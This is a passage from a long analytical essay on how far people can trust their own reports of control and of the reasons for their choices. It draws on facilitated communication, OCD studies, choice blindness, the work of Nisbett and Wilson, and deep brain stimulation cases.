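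In functional movement disorders, it is less clear whether patients are wrong about their control. They experience their movements as involuntary, although doctors find no neurological disease that would explain them. According to Wolpe and Rowe, the brain activity accompanying these movements resembles that behind ordinary voluntary movements. On Libet's clock task, patients also report their intention to move later than healthy people do, so the intention seems to coincide with the movement. The researchers who found this suggested that the movements feel involuntary because patients notice no separate intention beforehand. That is not enough to explain the feeling, since some healthy people in the button-press study described earlier also noticed no gap between intention and action, although they pressed when they chose to.

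In another theory that Wolpe and Rowe describe, misdirected attention gives too much weight to expectations at an intermediate level of the motor system. These expectations set off a movement that was not part of the patient's higher-level intentions, and the brain then attributes the movement to an outside cause. If this is right, the patient is wrong about where the movement came from but right that she did not intend it. Brain activity that looks voluntary does not show that she could stop the movement if she wanted to.

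In anarchic hand syndrome, which usually follows brain damage, one of a person's hands reaches for things and grasps them against her wishes. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Petrolini, 2020) includes the closely related alien hand syndrome among disorders in which people attribute too little agency to themselves. But someone who cannot stop her hand is right to deny controlling it, and would be mistaken only if she also denied that her own nervous system was moving it.

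### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication led facilitators with no illness or injury to deny what they had done, so those conditions cannot explain all such errors. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand, arm or shoulder of someone with little or no speech while that person types. It began in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* recounts that it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in people with autism, cerebral palsy or intellectual disability. Some messages alleged sexual abuse, so it became urgent to find out who was writing them.

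Wheeler and three colleagues ran one of the first American tests of facilitated communication in 1993. They expected to find evidence in its favour, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the method. They used a screen to show the client and the facilitator different pictures, then asked for the name of the picture. The typed word should name the picture seen by whoever was writing. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, report that the pairs typed the right name only when the facilitator had seen the same picture as the client. When the pictures differed, the only correct names were for pictures that only the facilitator had seen. Nerves or distraction might stop a client from answering, but they can't explain how she could name a picture she had never seen.

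The screen may have unsettled the clients, but another study, whose abstract is on the Behaviorist Book Club website, used no special equipment. With the facilitator absent, an experimenter showed each of 23 clients a picture of a familiar object and named it. The facilitator then helped the client type a name or description. Each client did this in blocks of three trials on two days, in their usual setting and with a facilitator of their choice. None could label the pictures accurately, so familiar surroundings were not enough to make the method work. All 23 had severe to profound intellectual disability, so the result does not show that every client would fail.

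Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators seem genuinely unaware of their part in the writing and are surprised by the evidence of it. Facilitators probably infer who is writing from the situation. A facilitator sees the client's finger on the key, believes the client has something to say, and thinks her own hand is only supporting the client's. The students in Wegner's yes-or-no experiment made a similar mistake when they credited their own correct answers to a partner who had heard no questions. A facilitator has only partial control, however. Her knowledge determines the letters, but she doesn't consciously plan the message, so she could not have stopped writing it simply by changing her mind about what to say.

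The method still has defenders. *Perspective* describes it as a step towards independent typing, with the facilitator withdrawing support as the client improves. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* studied nine non-speaking autistic people who pointed to letters on a board that an assistant held without touching them. It argues that they chose the letters themselves, based on how quickly and accurately they looked and pointed. But this was a different method, and speed is less direct evidence of authorship than a test in which the assistant and the person pointing have different information.

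### Both errors in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts. Someone with OCD may lock a door and doubt a moment later that she did, and she may fear that thinking about an accident will cause one. *An investigation of the experience of control through the sense of agency* (Borrelli, Tonna and Dar, 2024) pooled 15 studies to see whether both errors appear in experiments. Seven compared patients with healthy people, and eight compared people with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms with people who had few.

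Eight of the studies used implicit measures, such as intentional binding, and nine used explicit ones, mostly ratings of control; two used both. On the implicit measures, the high-symptom groups (patients and high scorers together) showed a weaker sense of agency than the comparison groups (Z = 2.697, p = .007). On the explicit measures, the groups did not clearly differ overall (Z = 0.239, p = .831), but the high-symptom groups claimed more control than the others in six studies where participants had no control over the outcome (Z = 4.089, p < .001) and less in two where participants had full control (Z = −4.361, p < .001).

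A Z value is the average difference divided by its standard error, so it shows how clearly two groups differ but not by how much. A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives differences of at least about 0.3 standard deviations on the implicit measures, 0.4 on the explicit measures without control, and 1 on the explicit measures with full control.

Borrelli and colleagues consider several explanations. A strong need for control might lead people to imagine that they have it, which explains the inflated ratings better than the low ones. A simpler possibility is that people with OCD have poor access to their own internal states and so make vaguer judgements, which drift towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that a person's rating is

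λc + (1 − λ)m,

where c is her actual control from 0 to 100, m is a middling guess of 50, and λ is the weight she gives to her own sense of what she is doing. If λ is 0.8, she rates her control at 10 when she has none and 90 when it is complete. If λ is 0.5, the ratings are 25 and 75. The second person makes both errors without having any special belief in her own powers.

The evidence for underrating is thin. Both full-control studies come from the same research group and used an unusual task, in which participants had to work out whether their eye movements were triggering a beep. The score was the share of correct answers, so a low score may show that participants were slow to spot the connection rather than that they felt little control. The no-control studies don't all agree, and the title of one reports a *reduced* sense of control in patients.

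The statistics are also hard to reconcile. If two averages lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than four standard errors away, a test of the difference between them should give a Q statistic of at least 16, but Borrelli and colleagues report 9.344. The test cannot have used the same estimates and standard errors as the separate results, which are probably less certain than their Z values suggest. Borrelli and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

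The implicit result has a different weakness, since its measures may not all capture the same thing. Three of the eight studies asked people to judge the tension in their own muscles after seeing false readings, which tests access to bodily sensations more than agency. Earlier research also found that the two most common implicit measures, intentional binding and the damping of self-produced sensations, do not correlate.

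### From patients to healthy people

Patients with these conditions show that a sincere report of control can be wrong, but not how often this happens in healthy people. Doctors diagnose anosognosia because the patient misreports her paralysis, so the high error rate among such patients is partly a result of selection. Brain damage can also cause errors that an intact brain never makes, and those errors are no reason to distrust healthy people's reports.

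To generalise from patients, we need evidence that healthy people make a milder form of the same error for the same reason, and for anosognosia we have some. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that healthy people often fail to notice small differences between the movement they intended and the one they made, even while their hands correct for the difference. They therefore regard anosognosia as an exaggerated form of normal unawareness. This gives us grounds to doubt a healthy person's report of exactly how her arm moved, but almost none to doubt her report that it moved, because a healthy brain does detect large differences.

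The case for a continuum is weaker in schizophrenia and OCD. Leptourgos and Corlett list a study of 30 healthy volunteers in which those more prone to delusion-like beliefs damped self-produced sensations less. About half of the OCD studies used people without a diagnosis. But a healthy person and a patient can get similar scores for different reasons. Petrolini offers false confessions as a healthy counterpart to the pathological guilt of patients who blame themselves for crimes they read about in the newspaper. Some people who confess falsely may come to believe their confession, but others only want the interrogation to stop, and their confessions are not evidence about their sense of agency.

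Facilitators are more useful evidence because they were healthy. Their mistake depended on an unusual arrangement. Two people shared one movement, the facilitator already had a strong belief about which of them was the author, and nothing in an ordinary session could prove her wrong. We should expect similar mistakes where those conditions recur, as they do with a Ouija board, and far fewer when someone types alone.

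## How well do people know why they chose?

Someone who types a message alone can be fairly sure that she wrote it, but she may be much less sure why she chose one word over another. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often healthy people give the wrong reasons for ordinary choices.

### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against self-knowledge. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

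Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they decided. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that none of his enemies was there. On this theory, people will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. If a stranger punches a man, for example, the man knows why he dislikes the stranger. The theory also implies that an outsider who hears what happened should be right just as often.

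Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows in the job-applicant study mentioned earlier. They varied whether participants were told they would meet the applicant, and whether her file described her as attractive, listed excellent academic credentials, or mentioned a spilled coffee or a car accident. Participants rated her and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, their answers correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, but outsiders who had read only a summary of each fact did equally well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, participants' answers correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the actual effects, and outsiders gave much the same wrong answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

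The criterion is a good one, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts. If we treat those five as a sample of the facts that might matter, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.94 to 0.79. Group averages also cannot show whether any particular participant was wrong.

The same problem affects another of their studies, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example of a given category that came to mind. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. When explaining their answers, students rarely mentioned the word pairs and said instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. But if 10 per cent would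 have given the expected answer anyway, about half of the students who gave it after a cue did not need the cue, so a student who credited his mother may well have been right.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that some other cause mattered more. They also say that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies therefore show that sincere, confident reports can miss a real influence, but not how often this happens in everyday life.

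### The shovel and the chicken shed

A neurological case avoids the uncertainty about individuals, because the experimenters knew what had caused a single choice. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech and his right hand, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

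The shovel went with the snow, but P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had not seen any snow. He explained, without apparent hesitation, that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, though he could have said that he did not know why he had pointed to it.

This very clear case of confabulation shows that a person who does not know the real reason for a choice can give a false one without noticing the difference. But the operation had cut the speaking hemisphere off from the relevant information, so the case does not show that healthy people usually don't know their real reasons.

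### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to observe healthy people explaining choices they had not made. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs down and slid one across the table to the participant, who picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to pass the participant the face they had rejected.

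The 120 participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to no more than 26 per cent if we include everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but making the two faces less alike did not help.

Some of the explanations must have been false because they cited features that only the face the participant had not chosen had. Others apparently described the face originally chosen, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those explanations and the rest. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on explanations given without a swap too.

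The radical reading goes too far. Suppose people always explain their choice by looking at the face in their hand and saying what they like about it. After a swap, this method gives the real reason only by luck, but without a swap it often will, because the features they like now are probably the ones they liked a few seconds ago. Explanations that sound the same may therefore come from the same process and still differ greatly in how often they are true.

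The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that supermarket shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps when experimenters switched the jam or tea they had just chosen. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), experimenters secretly altered people's answers to a political survey before a Swedish election, and people detected at most 22 per cent of the changes. Detection rates vary a good deal, however, and participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* detected 40.5 per cent of 264 altered ratings.

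### Did they really not notice?

Participants may also notice a swap and keep quiet. They might think they pointed to the wrong picture, or not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. If so, the reasons they give are not confabulations, because they know they are defending a choice they did not make.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out such reluctance. Other results make this less certain. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10 per cent of swaps at the time, but more than half afterwards. Some of the later reports may be hindsight, because people don't like to admit they were fooled, but the gap is large.

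In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured pupils, which widen with surprise, to test whether people notice a swapped choice without reporting it. Their 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants' pupils widened after the swaps whether or not they reported them. Participants also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that people detect changes covertly.

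The participants' later statements are good evidence that some of them noticed a swap and kept quiet. Some of the failures to report a swap are therefore probably due to politeness or indifference, and the published detection rates are best read as minimum figures. The pupil measurements are harder to interpret, because a brain can react to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from Argentina. People were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they did not detect the alteration, which the researchers called unconscious detection.

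But politeness does not easily explain what people did later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, without any swaps. After an ordinary first round, participants chose the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time. After a swap, they stuck with their original choice only 56.6 per cent of the time. When they had not detected the swap, the figure was 43.8 per cent, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. At the end of the experiment, when participants saw each face on its own, they also rated rejected faces higher after a swap (5.2 out of 10) than otherwise (4.6).

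This makes it harder to check a report against later behaviour. A participant says that she prefers the face in her hand, although she originally chose the other one, and then picks the face in her hand in the next round. Her later choice seems to confirm her report, but the false feedback, and perhaps defending it, helped make the report true. The effect does not always occur. The Swedish experiment shifted voting intentions, but Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift in Argentina.

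### Interpreting ourselves as we interpret others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed an explanation for such findings in a 2009 article, *Mindreading underlies metacognition*. People are good at working out what others think and want from their words and actions. Carruthers argues that we use the same ability on ourselves and have no separate faculty for observing our own decisions. On this account, P.S. saw his left hand pointing at a shovel and looked for a sensible motive, as a bystander would. *Depolarizing American voters* similarly suggests that choice blindness occurs because people see their altered survey answers and infer what reasons they must have had.

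On Carruthers's theory, we still know ourselves better than others know us, because we have more evidence. Maria can feel the draught, picture the street outside, and hear herself think "that traffic is unbearable". Her colleague can observe only her behaviour. But Maria still has to interpret that silent sentence, because it is not itself a decision. She does this too quickly to notice, so it seems to her that she observes her reason directly.

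The theory explains why confabulating a reason feels no different from knowing one, and why people make errors when the evidence is misleading. But those errors also fit a mixed view, on which people sometimes observe their reasons directly and interpret them when they can't. Carruthers objects that defenders of the mixed view need to say when people do which, since people themselves can't tell. That is a fair demand, but even if defenders can't meet it, direct access may still sometimes occur. To test whether it does, researchers need cases in which people should be able to identify their reasons correctly.

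### Asking better questions

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that the reliability of self-reports depended largely on what researchers asked and when. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), they defended reports that people make while doing a task. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say "720", "144" and "864" as she reaches each number. She is voicing what she is already attending to, which may slow her down but should not change the steps she takes. A question such as "why did you do it that way?" asks for something she may never have attended to, so she has to infer an answer. If the question comes much later, her answer also depends on her memory.

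When someone thinks aloud, a researcher can learn that she considered the price before the size, but not that something she never noticed influenced her. A stocking shopper who thought aloud would probably have talked about the weave. Ericsson and Simon's advice therefore makes some reports more trustworthy, but it doesn't contradict what Nisbett and Wilson said about the rest.

In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether the classic experiments had shown unawareness. They argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, come soon after the decision, be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows, and ask about what actually drove the decision. They thought the stocking study failed the last requirement. A shopper might examine the pairs from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. With four identical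 pairs, she will tend to end up on the right. She has judged quality at every step, so she is correct to say she chose on quality. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that people might have brought a habit of "shopping around" to the task.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection in the stocking study should be about. This defence supports the shopper's stated reason but not her denial that position made a difference. She may know the rule she followed without knowing what it would lead her to do, since she might well have chosen another pair if someone had laid out the stockings in the opposite order.

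### Comparing reported and fitted weights

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied choices in which people had a better chance of knowing their reasons. They ran five studies with 1,144 US participants after exclusions. In three of these, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine features. Two of the three used imaginary rental homes, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. In the other two studies, new participants tried to work out how earlier participants had chosen.

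The researchers inferred what mattered to each person by fitting the weighted-sum model described earlier for choosing flats. They let each weight range from −1 to 1 and added a number to represent how consistently the person chose the option with the higher weighted score.

People often take shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models in which a person chooses based on a single feature, weights every feature she considers equally, or considers which option is better on each feature but not by how much. The possible combinations gave six methods of choosing. Only 40 per cent of participants appeared to use the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they could have judged a participant's report inaccurate when she truthfully said that she looked only at size. Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts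 they knew, and it recovered both well.

After choosing, participants rated how much each feature had mattered to them and said which shortcuts they had used. The researchers then correlated each person's nine reported weights with their nine fitted weights.

| Choices | Average correlation | Average without people who used one feature | People who reported their whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
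| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies used a single feature, and they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. The others still did well, as the third column shows. People reported their method less accurately, though guessing would have been right only about 17 per cent of the time. Accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else.

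The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and most expected it to be lower than it was. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44. Their average guess for the share of people who would report their method correctly was 36 per cent, which was almost exactly right.

Two aspects of the studies probably helped the participants. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, including those who gave incoherent answers about whether a feature counted for or against an option. Some of those people may have had little idea how they chose.

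### Could an observer have done as well?

Nisbett and Wilson's criterion was that a self-report should be more accurate than an outsider's report. Morris and colleagues applied a demanding version of this test, in which each observer saw all 100 of an earlier participant's choices, copied them by pressing the same buttons, and then estimated the weights and the method. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

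The original participants still did better than the observers, whose average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (about 0.32). An attentive outsider could therefore achieve most of the choosers' accuracy for homes, but the choosers had a much larger advantage for films.

That advantage is evidence of privileged access, though not necessarily of introspection, since a participant may have known before the experiment that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically. The second finding is weak evidence, since two women of the same age may feel quite differently about kitchens. Morris and colleagues asked people for their weights only after they had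 chosen. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed a more direct check in 1977, which was to ask before people see the options. If those predictions matched the fitted weights as well as the later reports did, the reports would not depend on observing the decision.

Carruthers could also accept the result. A participant who silently thinks "not another tiny kitchen" has evidence that an observer lacks, and she may be inferring her reasons from it. So the study is evidence that people know more about their reasons than an informed stranger does, but it does not show how they know. The same method works for any system that makes choices and reports how much weight it gave each factor, and researchers have used it on language models.

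### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose that someone chooses between flats by rent, size and distance from work. The fitted weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she reports 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both sets average one third. Subtracting this gives deviations of 0.167, −0.033 and −0.133 for the fitted weights and 0.067, 0.067 and −0.133 for the reported ones. The correlation is the sum of the products of these deviations, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

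r = 0.0267 / √(0.0467 × 0.0267) ≈ 0.76.

She said that size matters to her as much as rent, but it matters less, so her self-knowledge is not as good as it looks. If flat A is better on rent by 0.5, flat B is better on size by 0.6, and they are equally far from work, then her fitted weights favour A by 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07, while her reported weights favour B by 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Anyone who relied on her report would predict the wrong choice.

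A correlation also ignores the size of the differences between weights. If she had reported 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the correlation would be exactly 1, because each reported weight would differ from the average by one tenth as much as the fitted weight does. Yet she would be saying that the three features matter almost equally, when rent counts two and a half times as much as distance. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1.

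With only three features, a high correlation may be luck. If the weights were random draws from a normal distribution, a person guessing blindly would get a correlation of 0.76 or more about 23 per cent of the time. A correlation that high is much less likely to be luck with nine features, though the figure for any one person is still a rough estimate.

Most importantly, the calculation covers only the features the researchers put in the model. Suppose a participant favours the home on the right of the screen, choosing it 70 per cent of the time when the two are equally good. The model has no term for this, and the researchers excluded only people who chose the same side in more than 80 per cent of trials. Because they placed the homes at random, her bias would add noise without consistently distorting the weights. She could report all nine weights perfectly and still sincerely deny that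 position affected her choices.

### When a stated reason deserves belief

The findings of Nisbett and Wilson and those of Morris and colleagues can both be true of this imaginary participant. When one home is much better, her lean to the right hardly matters. If she would otherwise choose the left-hand home 95 per cent of the time, the lean reduces this to about 89 per cent. When the options are identical, as the stockings were, no difference between them counteracts the lean. People seem to know fairly well how much they care about features they can see and compare, but to know little about influences they do not notice or would not think of as reasons. Ordinary choices fall between these extremes, because the features of a real flat are not listed in a table and some may affect people without their noticing.

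Repetition probably also helps people know why they chose. Someone who makes 100 similar choices can settle on a rule such as "take the bigger one" and remember it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know their own intentions in this way. Someone who chooses once between two faces may have no rule to remember.

A long delay makes a report less reliable, because people forget what was present and fall back on stock explanations. But delay cannot explain why the experiments disagree. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people within seconds or minutes, and the answers were often wrong. Morris and colleagues made participants wait seven seconds before each choice, so more than 11 minutes passed between the first choices and the questions about them, and the reports were still good. Asking promptly helps only if the person noticed the influence.

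People's motives can also affect how they explain their choices. Wanting a large kitchen isn't embarrassing, so participants in the home studies had little reason to hide it from the researchers or themselves. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied a more awkward subject in their experiments on emergencies. People were less likely to help when others were present, but participants persistently denied that the others had affected them. Vanity may explain some of these denials but probably not all, because people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would not affect their own behaviour or anyone else's.

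A flattering reason can still be true, but stating it is weaker evidence than admitting to an unflattering one, because people would tend to give the flattering reason anyway. Suppose a finance minister taxed sugary drinks either to reduce child obesity or to help her husband's company, and we think the two equally likely. If she would cite child obesity 90 per cent of the time when it was her reason and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, hearing her cite it raises the probability that it was her reason only from 50 to 60 per cent. If she would admit to helping the company half the time when that was her reason and 2 per cent of the time when it was not, an admission raises the probability that she did it for the company from 50 to 96 per cent.

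## What does reversibility show about a choice?

A listener who doubts a stated reason can weigh the speaker's words and also look for what would undo the choice. A choice can be reversible in at least three senses, and each suggests a different test.

Suppose Maria drinks two glasses of wine at lunch, then shuts the window and says she did it because of the traffic. A colleague who suspects the wine influenced her can wait for it to wear off and ask whether she still thinks shutting the window was a good idea (the removal test). He can ask her to open the window again, or to leave it alone for an afternoon, and see whether she can (the stopping test). Or he can wait for the traffic to clear and see whether she still shuts the window (the reasons test). The results can differ, because if Maria has a compulsion to shut windows, she might approve when sober of having shut this one and still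 be unable to leave it open.

### Switching off the suspected cause

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a device under the skin of the chest, which sends a current through them. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but it sometimes also changes a patient's mood or judgement. Because a doctor can switch off the current, the treatment allows a removal test that would be hard to arrange for most other influences on a choice.

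Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old man had received stimulation for Parkinson's disease for three years when doctors admitted him to hospital with mania. He was behaving chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. Adjusting the current returned his mood and insight to normal but left him bedridden, and the doctors could find no setting that avoided both problems. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and the doctors had him legally committed there.

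His answer is good evidence that his wish for stimulation was not merely a symptom of the mania, because he gave it when he was not manic. It is weaker evidence of what he would have wanted if he had been free of both mania and severe Parkinson's disease. Switching off the current removed the mania but brought back the disease, and a man who cannot leave his bed may accept almost anything to be able to move. The doctors found him competent, meaning that he could understand and weigh his options, but his illness could still have influenced which one he picked.

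Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes another patient, a 33-year-old German man who received stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik, whose work on the sense of agency came up earlier, tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him close to normal on both scales. The next day the patient asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused.

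The man was not euphoric when he asked, so his wish for more euphoria was not a product of euphoria. But he had felt 4 volts the day before and still remembered it after the current was turned down. Asking him again at 1 volt would not have given a neutral answer either, since he would have been very anxious and had good reason to want more current. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins argued that there was too little evidence that extra happiness of this kind would benefit a patient, given the costs. Their case did not depend on showing that the wish was somehow not his own, since a doctor can accept that a wish is a patient's own and still have grounds to refuse it.

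### Asking the same patient twice

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that doctors make such comparisons routinely. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a medical decision, doctors would change the device's state to see whether the ability returns. If the patient is already competent, doctors would offer to ask for the decision twice, once with the current on and once with it off.

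They illustrate this with a fictional patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. She can choose a simple operation that would make her more comfortable, or a harder one that might remove the cancer. She understands the options equally well whether her stimulator is on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and she finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable, but when it is off, she feels able to face them.

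Meier and D'Sa list five ways of settling such a conflict. Doctors could follow the preference that Ruth expresses in her usual state, her latest decision, or her earliest. They could record her reasons in each state and confront her with them in the other. Or they could change the treatments they offer until she makes the same choice both times. Meier and D'Sa do not say which way is best in general, because that would require a theory of what makes a preference authentic.

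Meier and D'Sa expect that confronting Ruth with her recorded reasons would give the most detailed assessment, but they also see why it could fail. Patients often cannot separate the effects of the current from their own reasoning, and combine both into one coherent account. Ruth might explain that she has never liked hospitals, much as the split-brain patient P.S. explained the shovel, and never mention her mood. A doctor would learn of the stimulator's influence by comparing her two decisions, but might find no trace of it in either explanation. Ruth cannot judge neutrally between the explanations either, because she is always in one state or the other when she reads them.

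Two different answers do not prove that the stimulator made the difference. Suppose that Ruth is torn, and would choose the harder operation 60 per cent of the time whether the current was on or off. If her answers are independent, the chance that two consultations produce different decisions is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Nearly half of all patients like her would appear to have an on/off conflict that the device did not cause. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments also sometimes changed their minds when nobody had swapped their choice. Doctors could ask several times with the current on and several times with it off, but this would take hours because the effects can take that long to fade. Ideally they would also hide from the patient whether the current was on, though someone with Parkinson's disease can often tell from her own movements.

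Meier and D'Sa hold that no further investigation is necessary if the two decisions agree. This is a reasonable rule for busy clinics, but agreement is not conclusive. Unlike a language model rerun from the same text, Ruth remembers her first answer and may repeat it to be consistent. The stimulator may also have changed her in ways that persist after a doctor switches it off.

Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, examines this last possibility. Inserting electrodes can scar brain tissue, and some patients who had stimulation for movement disorders for over four and a half years kept its benefits after it stopped, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. Pugh therefore rejects the blanket claim that deep brain stimulation is reversible, and distinguishes two senses of the word. An effect is reversible in the weak sense if it is not permanent, and in the "full-blooded" sense if someone can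 also control when it ends. A cold is reversible only in the weak sense, because nobody can decide when it ends. Many effects of stimulation are reversible in the full-blooded sense, at least in the short term.

A removal test requires full reversibility, since the tester has to be able to remove the cause and, ideally, restore it. The test also detects only the influence of what was removed. If years of stimulation have permanently altered Ruth's attitude to risk, she will give the same answer with the device on or off, and her doctors may wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

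### Is the "off" state the real person?

Meier and D'Sa argue that the answer a patient gives without stimulation is not always the one that truly represents her, even though the current comes from outside. A stimulator she has lived with for years may have become part of who she is, and her authentic preferences may be those she expresses with it on.

Many patients feel that deep brain stimulation restored their sense of self. *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* quotes a man called Dean, who said of life after surgery, "I know I'm back to me again". Others feel that it changed who they are. *I Miss Being Me* reports interviews with 17 Australian patients with Parkinson's disease, one of whom felt she was no longer the person who had gone into surgery and wished she could pull the device out. More of the 17 said they felt restored than said they had deteriorated,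 though some felt both.

In the study, patients' view of their illness before surgery was also related to how they felt afterwards. None of the four who had not seen the disease as intruding on their lives felt estranged from themselves after surgery, whereas eight of the other 13 did. The researchers call the correlation strong, but with so few patients it is only suggestive. If the two things were unrelated, there would still be about a 1 in 19 chance that none of the four felt estranged.

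These statements are self-reports, and patients can be wrong about whether they have changed. *Losing Meaning* notes that some patients insist they are the same as ever when their families say otherwise. "I'm back to me" may be an accurate comparison with the years before the illness, or it may be how feeling well seems to someone who has been ill for a long time. It would be circular to use such statements to decide which state is authentic and then use that state to decide which statements to believe.

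Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, suggest having patients reflect on the changes with stimulation both on and off. They would look for values that fit together and that the patient has, over a long period, either held or revised for reasons she can understand. They separate changes in someone's urges from changes in her values. One 70-year-old man developed an overwhelming sex drive under stimulation. Once it was satisfied, he returned to what the case report calls his normal self, and was dismayed that he had been unable to control urges he did not want. His values were intact, so he could still judge whether better movement was worth having these urges. Stimulation can also make patients apathetic, and a patient may be content to continue treatment because she no longer cares about anything. Pugh and colleagues would give her contentment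 much less weight, particularly if she objects when the current is off.

This proposal replaces the question "on or off?" with one about a person's history, which relatives and old letters can help answer. It works less well for people whose values were never settled, or who have been ill for so long that their values developed around the illness. Pugh and colleagues accept that in such cases a patient may have two coherent sets of values and no obvious basis for choosing between them.

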